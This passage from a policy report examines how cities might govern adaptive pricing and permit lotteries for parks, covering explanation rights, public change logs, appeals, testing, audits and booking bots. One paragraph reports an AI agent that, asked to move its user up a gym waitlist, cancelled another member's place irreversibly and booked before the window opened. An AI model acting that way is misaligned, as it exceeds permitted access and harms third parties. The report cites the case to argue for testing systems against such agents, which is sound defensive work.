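The later case, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), concerns what people can find out about automated decisions. An Austrian phone company turned down a customer because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too weak. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, according to the CJEU's press release, so a case can qualify even when little money is at stake. The court ruled that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Data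 Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the duty as explaining the procedure and principles, without handing over the algorithm. If a company claims the material is a trade secret, a court or regulator can examine it in private.

None of this applies to an entry price that depends only on a head count. The SCHUFA ruling concerns a value "based on personal data relating to a person", and a count of 1,400 people is not data about any particular person. A driver could make a narrower argument where cameras read number plates, as in New York, because the plate is personal data and the system uses it to decide who owes money. But that would at most entitle the driver to learn how the system matched the plate to the car, not why the toll was €9.

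Banning personalised prices protects visitors, but it also means the main European law that would entitle them to an explanation no longer covers the price.

### Whether AI law fills the gap

The EU's AI Act covers software whether or not it uses personal data. Its heaviest duties, such as keeping records and providing human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those listed in Annex III. That list covers AI used in road traffic only when it works as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

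The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) interpret the high-risk category for infrastructure narrowly. They exclude tools that only make infrastructure more efficient, and they cover only operators that a national government has formally designated as critical. In the Commission's examples, software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but software that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything is not. A toll that changes automatically falls between the two, because it affects traffic through the price drivers pay, and the lights still work if it fails.

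The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July, makes high-risk status even less likely. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A city's opponents could argue that a faulty toll might cause gridlock and block ambulances, a danger the Commission mentions for another traffic system. Even if they won, drivers would gain little, because the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions does not cover critical infrastructure.

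Parks and city centres are not on the infrastructure list. Annex III also covers software that decides who qualifies for essential public assistance and services. A hiking permit hardly fits that description, but access to a cooled garden for people with heart disease during a heatwave might. The preamble to the 2026 regulation cites tools that score applications for public permits as an example of AI outside the high-risk category, and warns that bias in these tools can shut some groups out of public services.

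Even for systems that do qualify, the timetable is generous. Duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies even to tools that use no personal data. It requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record explains what the tool does, how officials use it and how people can appeal. The standard would cover a department's tool that sets prices by head count. But it is government policy and gives individuals no right to sue, and councils, which run most city parks, can choose whether to follow it.

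In the United States, people can often demand notice and a hearing when an agency decides their individual case, but a price that applies to everybody looks more like a general rule. In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent without giving each owner a hearing. It reasoned that when a rule affects so many people, their political power over those who make it protects them. This is reasonable for residents, but a tourist or a commuter from another state lacks that power.

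A city that wants people to be able to question a changing price will therefore have to create that right itself, in the local law or regulation that authorises the software. Danaher describes a useful model from the US scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who proposed that people should be told when an algorithm has targeted them, be able to examine the evidence and logic behind its decision, and be able to appeal to an impartial judge.

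### A public record of the rule and every change

The law or regulation should state the objective, the highest price, the largest change allowed at once and the exemptions. The operator should publish a log of every change online within minutes. Each entry needs the time, the old and new price or quota, the data the software used, the software version and the name of anyone who intervened.

Suppose the park uses the one-cent formula. At 11:00 its camera counts 1,400 people, so the price rises from €5 to €9. At 11:20 a visitor who has just paid complains that the park looks half empty. A ranger counts 1,050 people and finds that the camera has been counting some visitors twice.

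| Time | Price | People on site | Entered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | €5 to €9 | 1,400 (camera) | Software, version 12 |
| 11:20 | €9 to €5.50 | 1,050 (hand count) | Duty manager, who corrected the count |

With the right count, the formula would have set a price of €5.50 at 11:00. If 120 people paid €9 in those 20 minutes, each overpaid by €3.50, and the park owes them €420 in total. It can refund them all without waiting for complaints. Without the log, each visitor would have known only the price they paid.

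A learning system needs the same log, plus a stored copy of every version. Keeping these copies is easy for a small program but may be impossible if a supplier runs the software on its own computers and replaces it without notice. The contract should require the supplier to keep old versions and hand them over when the operator asks. Lazar adds that the record should trace each decision back through the people who made it to the elected body that gave them the authority. This line of authority is often incomplete where a contractor has turned a vague instruction into code.

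### What to tell the person at the gate

When staff or a machine turn someone away from a full site, the operator can hand that person a notice. But when a visitor reads a sign, finds the price too high and goes home, nobody records a refusal. The operator therefore has to post its reasons beside the price, online and at the gate.

A notice for the full park could look like this.

> We could not let you in at 12:10 on Saturday 12 June 2027 because the park was full. Our limit is 1,000 people at a time, and it is the same for everyone. Software counts people in and out, and it used no information about you. We expect to have about 50 places at 13:00, which staff will give out in order of arrival. Please tell us now if you have a booking for this time, if you qualify for a reserved accessible place, or if you think our count is wrong. The duty manager, Ana Ruiz, is at the north gate and will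 answer within 15 minutes. She can let you in. If you decide to leave, we will refund your parking when you show this notice at the car park. You can see today's counts and every change we made at the gate and on our website. The city council sets the limit and will vote on it again in November. If you are unhappy with our answer, you can complain to the city ombudsman within 30 days.

The sentence about personal information has to be true. A park that gives residents priority would have to replace it with the facts it used, such as "our records show that you live outside the district", so that someone who moved house last month can correct them. A sign for a learning system could read "€8 until 13:00. Software chose this price to keep the park below 1,000 people. It can't charge more than €10." People would learn less from this than from a formula, but they could check all of it against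 the log.

Lazar's account would not require a personal notice for every refusal, since publishing the system's rules and records might satisfy the community. Such notices are still worth giving because they are often the only way someone new to the city learns that the records exist.

### A quick remedy and an official who can overrule the software

The first stage of any appeal has to happen at the gate and end within minutes, because a letter upholding a complaint three weeks later doesn't help a family that has driven two hours to get there. If software turns away 100 groups in the busiest hour, one group in ten appeals and each case takes six minutes, appeals will keep one person busy for the whole hour. The park can hold back ten of its 1,000 places so that successful appeals don't push the crowd over the limit.

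Visitors should be able to appeal only on the grounds that the facts are wrong, the operator broke its own rule, or they fall under a published exception. They shouldn't be able to argue that their trip matters more than other people's, because appeals would then give priority to people who argue well. A short list of emergency exceptions, such as bringing medicine to someone inside, can cover most cases where a rigid rule would be cruel.

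Objections to the rule itself need a slower route. A visitor who thinks the limit should be 1,200 wants a policy change that the duty manager has no authority to make. The operator should collect these complaints, publish them with its answers, and pass them to the elected body. An ombudsman or tribunal that doesn't depend on the park's income can hear the remaining disputes about individual refusals.

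The park also needs a named official who can overrule the software, but there are good reasons to doubt that such a person will do much. Danaher argues that people can't usefully review a system they don't understand, and that if they rely on experts to interpret it, power moves from the software to the experts. Danaher also points to chess teams of people and computers, where the best human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

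These objections are serious where the official must judge whether the software's score or forecast is right, but they matter less if the official's job is to handle problems the software can't detect. A ranger doesn't need to understand a neural network to notice that a camera is counting people twice, that a storm is coming, or that a disabled visitor's exemption hasn't registered. The official should be able to correct the data, grant a published exception, or switch to the fixed price and limit that the law sets for such cases, but should not adjust the price by instinct.

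The official needs independence to use this power. The software's supplier shouldn't employ them, and their pay shouldn't depend on the gate's revenue. They should record each intervention and the reason for it in the public log. An official who has rejected 300 appeals in a row may be supervising a very accurate system or may have stopped checking appeals properly, and someone else will need the records to tell which. Angry visitors may abuse an official whose name is published, so a park could instead show a staff number on the notice and name a senior manager who answers for the decisions.

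### Putting the system back to a vote

Lazar compares public authority to consent, which a person can withdraw. To make withdrawal practical with software, permission to use it should expire. The elected body could authorise the system for one season at a time, and the fixed price and limit would return automatically unless it voted to renew. Most systems would probably be renewed, but their supporters would have to defend them. If the permission had no end date, opponents would have to find the time and votes to remove a system that people had grown used to.

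Councillors can vote sensibly without reading code. They would decide on the objective, the limit, the price range and the exemptions after reviewing the season's log, refusals, successful appeals and complaints. A new objective should always go to a vote without waiting for the next review. So should a price that stays at its cap for more than, say, a tenth of opening hours, because the software is then no longer controlling the crowd.

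People who pay but can't vote need another way to be heard. Before renewing the system, the council could hold an online hearing, invite comments from everyone who bought a ticket or was refused one, and publish its replies. Neighbouring towns could have a seat on the committee that prepares the decision. Residents would keep control because they could still outvote outsiders on every point.

Giving reasons, hearing appeals and keeping officials answerable all take staff and money. A small park that can't afford this could publish a timetable of prices for the season, which would leave far less to explain.

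## Testing the system before launch and auditing it afterwards

A city that decides an adaptive system is worth the staff and money still has to find out whether the system works. Officials can do much of this testing before launch, in four steps that each expose visitors to a little more risk. After launch, they have to know which signs of failure to look for in the system's records, because visitors can't notice every fault.

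### Four tests before launch

The easiest test is to run the software on last year's records and see what it would have done. Take the park whose price changes each hour by one cent for every person above or below 1,000. Suppose the records show 1,400 people at 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00 on an August day when entry cost €5. The software would have charged €9, then €13, then €17. The last two prices are unreliable, because the recorded visitors were paying €5 and some would have stayed away at €9. But the test still exposes mistakes in the rule. For example, if a camera fails and records nobody on site, the formula cuts the €5 price by €10, to minus €5.

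Replay is more useful for a lottery, because people have already applied when the draw takes place, but it can't show whether a new rule would change who applies. With 4,000 applicants for 1,000 places, the operator can run the draw 10,000 times, and each applicant should win about 2,500 times, with a standard deviation of about 43. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its green-card lottery because a programming error had picked about 90 percent of the winners from people who applied in the first two days of a month-long window. About 22,000 people had already learned that they had won. A few test runs would have shown early applicants winning far too often.

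The next step is a parallel run, in which the software works on live data while staff keep using the old rule. The operator learns whether the cameras work in the rain and whether data arrive late. It also learns how good the forecasts are, if someone records each one and compares it with what happened. In December 2024 the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, planned to cut the average wait to seven weeks within a year. It postponed the target to summer 2026 in April 2025, and to November 2027 that same summer. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025), the agency's forecasts had missed the causes of a lasting rise in demand. A parallel run should last long enough to include a holiday weekend and a storm. It still can't show how people respond to the new prices, because nobody sees them.

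For that, the operator needs a limited trial with an end date, like Stockholm's. Choosing at random which days the software runs makes the comparison fair, but the trial also has to be long enough to detect the effect. Suppose the midday crowd varies by about 200 people from day to day. With 30 days under the software and 30 under the old price, the trial can reliably detect a difference of about 145 people, but a smaller effect could easily be mistaken for the effect of weather. A trial will probably miss rare emergencies, and resellers may not bother to write booking software for a temporary scheme. The operator should publish beforehand which results would count as failure, since otherwise almost any result can be presented as a success.

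The last step before the elected body votes is a public review of the results. People may point out that the goal is wrong, or that the trial measured nothing about their group. Phillips and colleagues include a checklist for auditing each draft of an allocation scheme, and the managers they interviewed warned against hearing only the "most and loudest". A public meeting won't find a coding error, so the review also needs someone who can inspect the software. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were already using, and six failed its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias.

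### How failures appear in the records

| Failure | Sign in the data | What the operator must record |
|---|---|---|
| The software miscounts the crowd | The count isn't zero after closing, or differs from hand counts | Entries, exits and regular hand counts |
| The system drifts from managing crowds to raising revenue | Prices rise while places stay empty | Price and head count at every update |
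| Price, language or lack of a phone shuts people out | Few applications from some districts, or many abandoned bookings | District, language and booking method |
| Crowds move to the next site | Nearby sites or cheaper hours fill up as this one empties | Counts at nearby sites, starting before launch |
| People book and don't come | The website has sold out but the site is below its limit | Bookings, cancellations and arrivals, linked by a code |
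| Prices swing | Price and crowd alternate between high and low | Every change and the count behind it |

Small counting errors build up. If the counters record 6,000 people entering and 5,700 leaving, they show 300 people in an empty park at closing time. Unless someone resets the counters, the formula will add €3 too much to the price every hour the next day.

On busy days, a system rewarded for revenue can charge the same price as one rewarded for filling the park. An auditor checking whether a system has drifted towards maximising revenue should therefore start with the days when the park had room.

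Booking records contain only people who tried to book, so they can look fair even when whole neighbourhoods are missing. The operator has to compare applicants with the local population, and count how many people open the booking page in each language and how many give up when it asks for payment. Researchers could measure the income gap in the river-permit rush only because the records included zip codes.

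Managers told Phillips and colleagues that they worried about visitors shifting to other places and times. To measure displacement to other places, a park needs visitor counts from neighbouring sites both before and after launch. If a charge removes 300 people from one beach and the next beach gains 250, the coast as a whole is only 50 people less crowded.

The managers also wanted data on no-shows but found it hard to get. DVSA can count its no-shows, and in 2024–25 learners failed to turn up for 52,054 tests, about 3 percent of those booked. But DVSA can't tell how many of the 84,901 tests that learners cancelled went to someone else, because its system deletes the link between booking and slot when a learner cancels. A permanent code for each slot would let DVSA trace them.

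Prices can swing because the software reacts to its own effects. Suppose people stay for about an hour, a price of €6 would bring exactly 1,000 of them, and each extra euro keeps 250 away. At €7, only 750 people come, so the one-cent formula cuts the price to €4.50. Then 1,375 people come, and the price jumps to €8.25. An hour later it drops to €2.63. The swings grow whenever the step (€0.01 per person) times the number of people each extra euro keeps away is more than 2, and here it is 2.5. With a step of half a cent, the price goes from €7 to €5.75 to €6.06 and settles down. Replay can't reveal this problem because the recorded crowd doesn't respond to the new prices.

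A badly chosen headline figure can hide any of these failures. DVSA lets people book up to 24 weeks ahead, and it defines the waiting time as the first week in which at least 10 percent of tests are still free. That figure can never exceed 24 weeks, however long people wait, and 70 percent of test centres had reached that limit in September 2025. The auditors pointed out that if DVSA went back to its old 18-week booking window, its average would fall from 22 weeks to 18 even though nobody would get a test sooner. Similarly, if a park reports only how many bookings it refuses, that number falls when people stop trying to book.

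### Booking bots and AI agents

Software has an advantage in online queues because it is faster than people. *Bots Gone Wild* (Merklin, 2026) describes a Financial Times test in which a commercial service that charges £1 per booking reserved one of London's roughly 1,400 public tennis courts within nine seconds of the booking window opening. DVSA releases most of its driving tests at 6 a.m. on Mondays. The standard fee is £62, but the National Audit Office cites reports of learners paying resellers up to £500.

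Suppose 4,000 people want 1,000 places in a park, and 1,000 of them pay for a bot. If places go to whoever books first, the bots could take every place. In a draw with one entry each, the bots' customers would win about 250 places, the same as without the bots. But if the draw accepted any name, a reseller could add 4,000 invented applicants and win about half the places.

Checking names doesn't protect a queue from resellers either. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019) explain in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* how resellers get around it. They book a slot under a false name, find a customer, cancel the booking, and rebook the slot in the customer's name as soon as it reappears. Slots they don't sell can end up as no-shows, and the German consulate in Beirut had many no-shows while it was fully booked. Putting cancelled slots back at unpredictable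 times doesn't help, because the resellers' software checks the website constantly.

The researchers propose collecting applications for a day, drawing lots in the evening, and putting any cancelled slot into the next day's draw. Applying quickly then gives no advantage, and a reseller who cancels a slot can't pass it to a customer. They tested this in a laboratory, with some participants playing resellers. The resellers kept entering the market, and made money, only when the system was first come, first served and demand was high. Under the evening draw, fewer than 20 percent of them were still entering by the final round, and they made no profit. Real resellers have more time to find loopholes than laboratory participants do. IPP's *Allocation of online appointments* (2021), a French policy brief, recommends the same system for public appointments such as passport renewals.

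AI agents add a different problem, because they can look for weaknesses as well as move fast. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) reports that Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian software company, let an agent running on Anthropic's Claude book a gym class. Bird was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the booking software let one user cancel another's place, cancelled the place of the person at the top, and couldn't undo it. It had also found a way to book weeks before the booking window opened. A draw wouldn't have prevented any of this, so operators should let agents attack a copy of the booking system before launch.

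Some automation is harmless or even useful. *'Tis the season to reserve your campsite* (Folsom, 2026) describes a website that alerts campers when someone cancels, helping to fill places that might otherwise stay empty. Merklin once booked courts for a player who was busy when the window opened, and argues that a bot does much the same favour. In a draw with one entry per person, it doesn't matter whether the entrant, a friend or an agent fills in the form. But agents could make entering so easy that people apply for every date. If the number of entrants for 1,000 places rose from 4,000 to 40,000, the odds would fall from 25 percent to 2.5 percent, and many winners would hardly care about going. Asking winners to confirm would free some of those places.

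Bans are hard to enforce. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book restaurant tables, but *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) describes AI apps that still do it. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) reports that United has banned unauthorised agents that book flights, and quotes a CBS News report that such agents need customers' payment details and other credentials.

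Britain has gone further. DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) explains that since 12 May 2026 it has been illegal for anyone but the learner to book a driving test. Learners can also move a test only twice, down from six times, which makes swapping slots harder. But tests still go to whoever books first. DVSA's *New driving test booking rules* reports that the agency has suspended 1,178 licence numbers from online booking after detecting unusual activity. Under the old rules, a third party with a learner's licence number could book without the learner's knowledge, so a suspension may affect a victim of the abuse, who will need a quick way to appeal.

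Limiting people to one entry somewhat reduces privacy, because the operator has to know who each person is. DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) adds no identity checks for now but makes an email address compulsory. A driving-test agency already needs to know who its candidates are, but a park that demanded passports would create a record of where people spend their weekends and exclude anyone without papers. The park could instead print a name on each booking, let people prove it at the gate with any document, and delete the names at the end of the season. Someone could still enter under two names, but only with documents for both. A stricter check makes sense only where bookings are valuable enough to attract resellers.

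### Auditing a draw with published odds

Suppose the park has run its draw, with 1,000 places for 4,000 applicants and published odds of 25 percent. One district sent in 400 applications. It should have about 100 winners, but chance will move the number around. For n applicants with odds p, the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 8.7

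If a fair draw should produce about 100 winners, 90 would be unremarkable. A count of 70 would be about 3.5 standard deviations too low, and a fair draw would produce a number that low only about once in 5,000 tries.

Such a shortfall is reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud. An auditor who checks 50 districts in each of 20 draws makes 1,000 comparisons, and the chance that at least one shows such a shortfall by luck is nearly one in five. The cause may also be something other than cheating. The software may have rejected some of the district's addresses, its residents may have applied for busier dates, or winners may have lost their places because the confirmation emails went to spam. Comparing the winners at the moment of the draw with the permits finally issued would show whether the fault was in the draw or the confirmation step.

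Small groups are harder to check. A village with 40 applicants should have ten winners, give or take 2.7, so seven winners, the same 30 percent shortfall, could easily be chance. Over ten draws, though, 70 winners from 400 applications would be as suspicious as before.

Statisticians applied this kind of reasoning to the US military draft. In December 1969 officials drew birthdays from a container to decide the order in which young men would be called up. With 366 dates, every month's average position should have been near 183.5. December birthdays averaged about 122, so men born in December were more likely to go to war. Officials had added the dates month by month and mixed them poorly. For the next draw they used two drums, one for dates and one for positions.

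The park's audit is harder when the odds change every hour. Suppose half of the 4,000 applicants applied when the odds were 40 percent and half when they were 10 percent, so the average is still 25 percent. If 100 of the district's 400 applicants applied at the higher odds and 300 at the lower, a fair draw would produce an average of 100 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.1 = 70 winners from the district, which is the result that looked suspicious. The auditor would then need to find out why so many people from this district applied when the odds were low. Perhaps the better odds came mid-morning on a working day.

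The auditor needs each applicant's district, the time of the application, the odds at that moment and the result. With these records and the change log, the auditor can check whether the software lowered the odds whenever applications from certain districts came in. The operator can store a code instead of each applicant's name and delete the records after the season's review.

Prices are harder to audit than odds, because there is no published figure for how many people from a district should have bought a ticket. People who see €10 and go home leave no record unless the operator counts visits to the price page. Prices also rise when the site is busy, so comparing sales at different prices mixes the effect of the price with the effect of the crowd. Taking a euro off in randomly chosen hours would separate the two. If people from one district come much more often in the discounted hours,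 the price is probably keeping some of them out.

### When to suspend the system and what to use instead

The rules for suspending the system should be in place before launch, when nobody yet has poor results to explain. If any condition in those rules is met, the official named in law should switch the software off.

- The software's count differs from a hand count by more than 10 percent, and staff can't correct it within an hour.
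- The price leaves its legal range or changes without an entry in the log.
- The price reverses direction at four updates in a row.
- Rerunning a draw from the published list produces different winners.
- One user can change or cancel another's booking.

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a trial should show whether they would shut the system down every week. A shortfall like the 70 winners should start an inquiry with a deadline of, say, two weeks. If the shortfall recurs in the next draw, or nobody can explain it by the deadline, the system should stop.

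The fallback should be a rule that staff can apply from a printed sheet. For prices, that means a published timetable. For a changing daily limit, it means the lowest number in the permitted range, which is 320 visitors a day at the viewpoint described earlier. For permits, staff can hold an equal-odds draw. A queue at the gate is good enough for an afternoon, but over a season it would favour people who live nearby. An online queue is the worst choice if bots caused the suspension. People who already hold bookings should keep them, and staff should practise switching to the fallback at least once a season.

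After a faulty draw, the operator has to decide what to do about the people who won. The State Department held a new green-card draw, so most of those 22,000 people lost a prize the government had told them was theirs. That was hard to avoid because the fault had affected nearly every winner. If the inquiry into the district with 70 winners finds that the software was at fault, the park could keep all 1,000 winners and offer the district's losing applicants 30 extra places, taken from the next draw. The repaired software should pass the replay and the parallel run again before it controls a gate.
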